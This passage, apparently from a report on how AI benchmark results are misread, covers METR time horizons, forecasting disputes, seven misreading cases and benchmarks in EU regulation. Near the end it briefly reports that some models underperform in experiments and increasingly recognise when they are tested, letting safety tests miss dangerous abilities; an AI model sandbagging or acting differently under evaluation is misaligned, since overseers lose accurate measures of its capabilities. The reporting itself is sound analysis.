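The interval also leaves out some choices that METR made in its analysis. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its software, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would matter. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was the most sensitive:

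| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method, corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| The same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |

(METR's note gives some of these only as percentage changes, from which the approximate times follow.)

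The second row looks paradoxical because better performance lowers the 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make METR's software fit a flatter curve. A flatter curve drops below 80% at shorter task lengths and below 50% at longer ones, so removing those failures raises the 80% horizon and lowers the 50% one. Across the alternative curves that METR tried, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, and the 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks.

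The last row shows that a few tasks can move a horizon by hours. Opus 4.6 did much better when METR included the published tasks, and most of the difference came from four research tasks in which the model has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 is particularly good at such tasks, and it succeeded every time at one of the four that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Contamination could also explain a difference like this, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

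The choice of success rate also changes how fast progress seems. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon grew less than threefold, from 25 to about 70 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the flat curve, and METR also changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the published interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and all the alternatives in the table fall within it. METR therefore does not consider its estimates refuted, but most of the changes it tried would lower the 50% horizon. A newspaper that reported "12 hours" would have been more likely to overstate than to understate the model's horizon on these tasks.

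### When the models outgrow the tasks

METR had already added longer tasks in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) still described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". The set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart did not yet list horizons for some other recent models, including GPT-5.5, so it was not a complete record of the best AI available.

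A larger update followed on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about one working week and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

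Faisal's headline leaves out both the 50% success rate and the kind of work. But both articles also understate how much progress has sped up. They say METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, and four months only as a possible faster pace in 2024. A reader of either article would think the pace had hardly changed, when it is now nearly twice the original long-run rate.

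The open-ended tasks test judgment, which is harder to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both reports can be true if work can clear the bar without being useful to METR. But Faisal's summary, that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, leaves out the improvement.

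### What critics say about the chart

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR tests models on contrived software tasks and bases its human completion times on a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. It acknowledges that METR has been open about the first problem but considers it less open about the second. The choice of people matters a great deal, because a horizon depends as much on how fast they work as on what the model can do. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers.

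In Kwa's note, METR replies that the long-run trend matters more than any single horizon and is much more certain. The arithmetic supports this. If METR's testers all took twice as long as typical engineers, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Random errors also matter less over a long period. Ten doublings at seven months each take 70 months. If the latest estimate is double the true value, there were only nine doublings in that time, at about 7.8 months each.

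An independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), came to the same conclusion after accounting for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's standard method treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the differences between METR's testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This partly offsets the corrections in METR's March note, most of which lowered the horizons.

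This defence is weaker for recent changes in pace. Three doublings in a year mean one every four months, but if the last estimate is twice the true value, there were only two, or one every six months. The errors may also grow with the length of the task. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR had estimated the length of most of its longer tasks without timing anyone. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the untested possibility that stronger testers took on the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

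Another objection is to the unit. The AI researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji told MIT Technology Review that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This casts doubt on how fast models seemed to improve while crossing that range. It matters less for the growth since OpenAI's o3, which already had a horizon of about 110 minutes, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

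The most serious challenge comes from data on real work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

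Naam's headline goes too far if it refers to METR's own measurements, because the METR-style estimates are other people's extrapolations from a different index of AI ability. METR also warned from the start that its tasks were cleaner than real work. But Naam also points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, which METR's usual reply does not address. If horizons on real work double more slowly, then the trend in METR's chart does not carry over to real work any better than the hours do. METR's 2025 study of other domains suggests the trend may carry over, since it found that horizons differed in length across domains but grew at similar rates. Four months of data from one company cannot settle the question, partly because staff may hand over messier tasks as the models improve.

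### From a trend line to a date

Forecasting from the trend requires a starting horizon and a doubling time. The 2025 paper extrapolated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2030. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* says many people read this as a prediction that AI would be able to automate much of the economy within five years. It objects that this would follow only if the results applied to work other than software.

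The width of METR's intervals matters here too. These are the dates at which models would reach a one-month horizon, calculated from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025:

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 49 min (low end of the interval) | September 2029 | January 2028 |
| 4 h 49 min (METR's estimate) | November 2028 | August 2027 |
| 20 h 25 min (high end) | August 2027 | November 2026 |

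The interval for this one model moves the date by 25 months at the slower pace and 14 months at the faster one. Later results have ruled out the earliest date, since GPT-6 Astra's horizon was only about a week. If that estimate is right and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027. Even at the old pace, they would reach it before the end of that year. The original forecast of 2030 now looks too cautious for this kind of task.

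Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative, but declined to take the 12-hour figure literally. Astra's working week is at the upper edge of Cotra's predicted range.

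Other forecasters use the trend to predict artificial general intelligence (AGI). *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and says this suggests AGI in about three years. The post also forecasts that growth will slow again. Moving from software tasks to AGI requires assumptions that cannot be tested with the chart.

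The most influential assumption is often about the shape of the curve. Under exponential growth, each doubling takes the same amount of time. But an AGI could presumably do a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity. Kwa considers this a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

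As a simplified example, suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and the next doubling takes seven months. After ten doublings, the horizon is about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work.

| Each doubling takes | First three doublings | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 19 months | 46 months |
| The same time | 21 months | 70 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 23 months | 112 months |

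After three doublings, the scenarios are only four months apart, a gap that METR's wide intervals could easily hide. By the tenth doubling, they are five and a half years apart. In the first scenario, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a setting of this kind, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", in its model of AI progress. According to Kwa, changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over a company's coding, from 2028 to 2050. There is little data on which value is right. A date from this model therefore depends heavily on the forecasters' judgment about future growth, even though the model also uses METR's measurements.

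The group has since shortened its forecasts, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. The main reason for the change was a different METR estimate, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. This estimate is also easy to misquote. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Newsroom America shortened this to a claim that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two".

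## What the seven cases have in common and where they differ

Each of the seven cases involves several scores. The table takes one central misreading from each.

| Misreading | Condition lost or changed | Effect | Disclosed at the source? | Who caught it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC: Llama 3.1's 90% and more taken for a score on Chollet's puzzles | Which benchmark | Overstated AI | Only through the label "ARC Challenge" | A forum user | In the same thread |
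| MMLU: Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 | Prompting and number of attempts | Overstated Gemini's lead | Yes, in a footnote | The Decoder, among others | Around the launch |
| FrontierMath: o3's 25% taken for the released model's level | Model version, computing power, set of problems | Overstated AI | Partly, on the livestream | Epoch AI | Four months |
| Chatbot Arena: Llama 4 Maverick's second place | Model version | Overstated AI | Yes, in the launch post | The Arena, among others | Two days |
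| SWE-bench Verified: scores taken at face value | Faulty tests and contamination | Both | No, nobody knew the extent | OpenAI | More than a year |
| ARC-AGI-3: GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% set against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% | Harness | Overstated the gain | Yes | ARC Prize, which published both harnesses' scores | At publication |
| METR: horizons taken for the time an AI can work alone | Unit and success rate | Mostly overstated AI | Yes | METR | Nine months after the paper |

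Missing disclosure explains fewer of these errors than one might expect. For MMLU, the Arena, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's horizons, the original source stated the condition that readers later missed. Meta's "ARC Challenge" label was correct, but it helped only readers who knew there were two benchmarks called ARC. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified are the clearest exception, because no company could have disclosed a problem whose size nobody had measured.

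A source can disclose a condition without explaining how it affects the result. Google mentioned the different prompting in a footnote, but not that it decided the ranking. METR explained its method at length, but many people still misread the hours it reported.

How quickly someone caught the error depended largely on how hard it was to check. Anyone could download Maverick and see that it behaved differently from the Arena version. Epoch AI had to wait four months for OpenAI to release o3, and OpenAI needed at least six engineers per task to find the faulty tests.

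### Level, ranking and trend

An error can distort scores without much changing the ranking of models or the trend over time. The corrections to FrontierMath raised every model's score but hardly changed the ranking, and uniformly slow human testers would lengthen METR's time horizons without changing the doubling time.

Other cases distort the ranking of models or the trend in their progress. Changing the prompting method reversed the order of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra on MMLU. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests kept the leading models' scores close together near 80%, so progress seemed to have stalled. Comparing Astra with Sol distorted the trend because it combined the effects of a better harness and a better model.

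Whether an error matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If every score is five points too low, a company can still tell which of two models scored higher, but a regulator with a fixed threshold may wrongly conclude that a model falls below it.

### Sellers' choices and honest differences of method

Google's choice of which GPT-4 score to show and Meta's choice of which version of Maverick to enter both favoured the company's own product. OpenAI omitted 23 SWE-bench tasks, but there is good evidence that it did not choose them to make GPT-5 look better.

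OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 differed mostly because OpenAI reported a best effort and Epoch AI a standard run, and both approaches are defensible. OpenAI had a commercial motive for wanting a higher score on ARC-AGI-3, but its objection to the standard harness was still sound.

Benchmark makers also choose how to present results. ARC Prize's launch slogan for ARC-AGI-3, for example, made AI look further behind people than it was.

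Six of the seven misreadings in the table mainly overstated AI, but this is weak evidence about errors in general, because rivals and journalists have more reason to check a record score from a large company than a poor result for an old model. Several cases also led to a second misreading in the opposite direction. Some people dismissed o3's 25% as hype, and Maverick's fall to 32nd place made it look worse than it was.

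### Which benchmarks companies show

Larger samples give a better idea of how typical the seven cases are. For *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 developers named in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The announcements named 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Even the most common, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. If each announcement had chosen its benchmarks independently, two releases picked at random would both have reported AIME 2025 about 22% of the time. The 63.2% figure overstates how hard comparison is, though, because an obscure benchmark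 counts as much towards it as GPQA Diamond.

Developers also described the same test differently. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI listed it once under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compared two companies' "reasoning" scores could be comparing a coding test with a science test.

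Known faults did not stop developers from using a benchmark. In July 2025, the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that published research contradicted. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after that report. Baack and colleagues infer that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. This is plausible, but nearly half the year remained when the report came out, and the exam might have spread faster without the criticism.

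The study can't show how often companies leave out test conditions, because Baack and colleagues merged labels such as "HumanEval Pass@1" and "HumanEval" into one entry. The *Evaluation Cards* collection is better evidence on that point, and nearly all of its results lacked at least one basic setting. Baack and colleagues also found no benchmark for bias or safety in the announcements, but they left out system cards, where companies usually put those results.

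### How researchers build and use benchmarks

Some problems begin before a company chooses a test. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected and reviewed the final 445.

Only 16% of these papers used statistics to compare results. Just over half (53%) offered evidence of construct validity, but that count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only argued that their design captured what users want. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exams reused as benchmarks can also have hidden limits. AIME allows no calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with,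 and a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude in *The Benchmark Trap*, based on this review, that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a benchmark may be good even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, and the review did not test whether the benchmarks measured what their developers claimed.

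Academic papers that use benchmarks or similar tests often err in the other direction. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of 18,574 papers, the gap between the tested models and the best available model grew by about 4 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, about half the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The odds that an abstract drew its conclusion about "AI" in general also rose by 23% a year.

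Several small handicaps in a test can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine choices, such as an older model, no tools and no reasoning. If each choice preserves 95% of a model's performance and the effects multiply, the model keeps 63% of its performance (0.95⁹). If each preserves 90%, it keeps 39%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because real effects overlap.

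### The missing study of news coverage

Less is known about the last step, from the announcement or paper to the news. A search of research papers found no study that measures how news reports handle benchmark results. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) notes that large studies of AI coverage typically use methods such as topic modelling and sentiment analysis to identify broad trends. These methods can show that coverage became more positive, but not whether an article named the right version of a test.

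Baack and colleagues cite two works on AI coverage that differ somewhat. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2024) argues that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often take their claims at face value. João Magalhães and Rik Smit (2026) studied three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil and found less hype than Nielsen describes. The newspapers treated AI's impact as inevitable but its direction as disputed. The seven cases show that reporters do leave out the harness or the number of attempts, but neither work covers how often this happens, and nobody seems to have counted.

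### Why the errors keep happening

Eriksson and colleagues looked for causes in about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. They chose works that criticise benchmarks, so their review is better at explaining how problems arise than at showing how common they are.

One cause is commercial, since a high score attracts customers and investors, while a careful evaluation takes time and may reveal weaknesses. Another is that researchers get less recognition for work on datasets than for building models, which may help explain why faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified went uncounted for so long. A third is habit. A benchmark used to launch a popular model can become a standard, and later developers then need it for comparison.

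Outsiders often lack the means to check a result. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 leading benchmarks in which only four provided scripts for repeating the published results. A single number is also convenient, even for people with nothing to sell. METR sells no model, but people still repeated its figure of "4 hours 49 minutes" more widely than the confidence interval.

### Whether errors cancel out across benchmarks

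Someone could accept all of this and still trust the broad picture. If the errors in different scores are unrelated, some will flatter a model and others will hurt it, and an average over many benchmarks will be much more accurate than any single score. Suppose each score has a typical error of *σ* points and the errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another. The typical error of an average over *k* benchmarks is then

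$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

For a typical error of six points, this gives:

| Benchmarks in the average | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 3.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 12 | 1.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 40 | 0.9 points | 4.3 points |

Averaging scores works well against unrelated errors, such as a wrong leaderboard entry or a mix-up of names. It does little against errors that affect many scores at once, such as when a company uses its best harness throughout a chart. It also doesn't help a reader who has misunderstood the unit.

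There is strong evidence that benchmarks rank models similarly. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed Artificial Analysis's scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at one effort setting. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Zhu also took four benchmarks of professional or agentic work and predicted the scores on each from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation. A summary with three dimensions raised this only to 81%, so one general score captured most of the differences between models.

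Epoch AI found a similar median correlation, 0.73, in its own collection of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, but its data also come from Artificial Analysis, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an exception, with almost no correlation (0.04) between the coding test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, though that figure may rest on only a few models.

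In the Llama 4 case, the released Maverick's score on a broader measure, Artificial Analysis's index of seven tests, was a better guide to its general ability than either second or 32nd place on the Arena.

But Artificial Analysis tests every model itself, with one harness, so Zhu's result shows only that benchmarks agree when the conditions match. Scores from different companies' charts may not agree as well.

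High correlations between benchmarks are also weak evidence of how models released at about the same time compare. For example, two benchmarks might rank 12 models, three from each of four generations. If both place every newer generation above every older one but order the three models within each generation in exactly opposite ways, their rank correlation is still 0.89. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor, and Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates tends to raise its correlations. High correlations therefore support the conclusion that recent models are much better than those of two years ago, but they do not show which of this month's models is best.

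Claims about the speed of progress are less reliable than rankings of models. Zhu cites a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

Besides agreement between benchmarks, construct validity requires that the correlations distinguish different abilities, as Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Because the difference is so small, the scores are better evidence of general improvement than of improvement in mathematics or coding specifically.

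It is unclear how far that general improvement extends beyond the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the improvement. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or developers may be working separately on many abilities that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but they would be a good guide to tasks that nobody has trained for or tested only if the first explanation were correct.

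Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the second explanation. After it removed the general component, the next-largest pattern in the scores separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that is missing from their training data, but outsiders don't know what that data contains.

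## How benchmark scores are used in regulation and forecasting

Regulators and forecasters have to act on benchmark scores without knowing how well those scores reflect ability on untested tasks. A misread score can lead a regulator to overlook a dangerous model, or make a good forecast look wrong.

### Benchmarks and computation in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent.

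Before it designates a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Those listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the training computation, the types of input and output, and benchmarks and evaluations. The benchmark criterion also covers the tools the model has access to. The Act therefore takes tool access into account, but it doesn't specify a benchmark or a passing score.

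Under Article 51, a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic calculations. This threshold does not depend on benchmark scores, so a better harness or an easier subset cannot affect whether a model meets it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% with the same training computation.

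The threshold on training compute can miss some improvements in a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers can improve a model by letting it compute more when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. Scores can also matter for models above the threshold, because a company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Low scores would support that argument, even if a poor test harness had caused them.

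The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A regulator therefore needs scores measured under the same conditions. Suppose the leading model scores 80% in its maker's harness, and a new model scores 70% in a plain harness but would score 82% in one as good as the leader's. A regulator who compared the published scores would wrongly conclude that the new model falls short.

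One study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining many existing benchmarks into a simple measure of capability. Zhu's results support this approach, though combining scores would not remove errors that many of them share. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which it describes as still in development. Neither proposal is a rule.

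The Act's documentation duties could prevent more misreadings than its classification criteria. Article 53, quoted in the online guide *EU AI Act*, requires companies to keep technical documentation of their models, including evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds commitments for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to report how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and across model versions and settings.

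Those are many of the details that headlines leave out. But the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

### Capability thresholds inside companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI commits to sufficiently minimising the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

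Coding tests inform these decisions. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro, it wrote that accurate measurement matters for decisions under the framework, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). When it introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had already written that it had to examine evaluations to avoid underestimating or overestimating models in important risk categories.

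Such an error could change a decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company treats a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified as a warning sign. If 16.4% of the tasks are impossible, a model that solves 95% of the others scores 79% and doesn't trigger the warning. A weaker model that solves 70% of all the tasks through skill and reproduces memorized fixes for 40% of the rest would score 82% and trigger the warning.

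OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to people, who can consider more than the score. But they can account for faulty tasks only if they know about them, and OpenAI first audited SWE-bench Verified a year and a half after its release.

### What the International AI Safety Report tells governments

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. In another study, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it.

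Tests can also make models look weaker or safer than they are. Bengio and colleagues report that some models have underperformed in experiments, and that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them. A safety test may therefore miss a dangerous ability.

In one sentence, the report itself cites a result without giving the model or the date. It states that "the most capable systems" succeed half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes. These figures match METR's results for GPT-5, so they are correct for that model.

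However, the report came out in February 2026. By then, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at about twice GPT-5's, and within weeks it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about five times GPT-5's. A minister who took the sentence as current would have underestimated the best models. The introduction explains that the evidence dates from before December 2025, but readers who go straight to the passage on current limitations will miss that.

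The report's opening summary errs in the other direction by saying that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. That claim is based on an 80% success rate, which a later chapter describes as probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings. These are small errors in a careful document, and there is no sign that either changed a policy.

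Evidence that scores have misled policymakers is generally thin. *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* (Turobov, 2025) argues that record results like o3's may persuade governments that AI is ready for sensitive areas such as criminal justice and welfare. This is plausible, but the article gives no example of a government decision that relied on a score. Its main test of political judgment is one answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a British compensation scheme, which is weak evidence about o3.

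### How judges settle a forecasting question

Forecasters often predict the best score on a benchmark by a certain date. Someone then has to decide which scores count. In October 2025, for example, "What is the best score on FrontierMath?" had at least four defensible answers:

| What counts | Best score |
|---|---|
| One model's single run in Epoch AI's own tests | 29% |
| Any score a company had reported | at least 32% |
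| Problems that one OpenAI agent solved at least once in 16 tries | 49% |
| Problems that any model had ever solved in Epoch AI's runs | 57% |

The first and last figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The 32% is OpenAI's result for o3-mini, and a trader on the prediction site Manifold cited the 49%.

AI Digest runs a yearly forecasting survey that has to specify which benchmark scores count. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the first one, which drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Its FrontierMath question allowed tools and any harness, on two main conditions. The AI could not cost more than paying a person to do equally well, and it could not submit several answers and have the grader pick the correct one. Eli Lifland, who judged the results, considered a consensus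 score (based on the AI's most common answer across several attempts) acceptable within the cost limit.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for the five benchmarks in the survey. Where the table lists two starting scores, the second applied after OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Complication |
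|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | The outcome covers only five of the seven tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | The judges did not count the 71.7% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Another model had already scored 45% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Most of the tasks changed during the year |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | OpenAI measured the start and Epoch AI the outcome |

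The forecasts look good overall, but the OSWorld result does not show that AI had caught up with computer science students. The final AI score of 72.6% is just above the students' 72.4%, but the students took the original test, and a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks.

The survey's organisers did not know that the US government's AI safety institute had measured a Cybench score of 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had started from 45% and expected the same gain of 27 points, they would have predicted 72%. The outdated starting score may therefore explain about half of their 20-point error.

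The starting score also affects how fast progress on SWE-bench Verified appears. According to Binksmith and colleagues, o3's 71.7% was the best of five attempts, and the best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* measures progress from 72% and calls the rise to 74.5% by mid-2025 surprisingly slow, since the group's scenario had predicted 85%. The prediction was too high in any case, but measured from 62%, the rise was 12.5 points instead of 2.5.

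Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had lowered the SWE-bench scores, but OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found so many that a score of 88% would be nearly impossible unless a model had memorised fixes. Forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark more than the models' abilities.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

The most accurate forecast in the table, 40% for FrontierMath, owes its accuracy partly to luck. Forecasts made before o3's announcement had a median far below the outcome, and later ones had a median somewhat above it. Combining the two groups gave almost exactly the right answer.

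The judges were also unsure where the year had started. OpenAI had reported 25.2% for o3 but not the cost, so nobody knew whether the run met the survey's cost limit. In a discussion on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, Lifland estimated the cost per problem at two levels of performance:

| | Cost at a score of 8% | Cost at a score of 25% |
|---|---|---|
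| A person | $200 | $1,000 |
| o3, first estimate | $20 | $10,000 |
| o3, revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 |

o3 was cheaper than a person at 8% and more expensive at 25%, so the highest score that counted was the point between them where the costs were equal. On a logarithmic scale, that point is about 16% with the first estimate and 24% with the revised one. The official starting score thus rose by half because of a new guess about OpenAI's spending.

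Traders on another Manifold market argued over whether OpenAI's 32% for o3-mini should count, since Epoch AI had measured a much lower score. One compared OpenAI's result to a score on a college entrance exam taken with unlimited time and several tries. Another replied that OpenAI had not used the answer key to choose its best run, and that the combination of model and harness matters more in practice than the model alone. Both arguments are reasonable, but the first trader wanted to compare models, while the second wanted to know what AI could do.

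The final score made this dispute irrelevant, but chance could still have changed the market's result. The score of 40.7% corresponds to 118 correct answers on Epoch AI's 290 problems, and the market had a boundary between brackets at 40%. Three fewer correct answers would have put the score in a lower bracket and paid different traders. The score's 95% confidence interval extends about 5.7 points, or 16 problems, in either direction.

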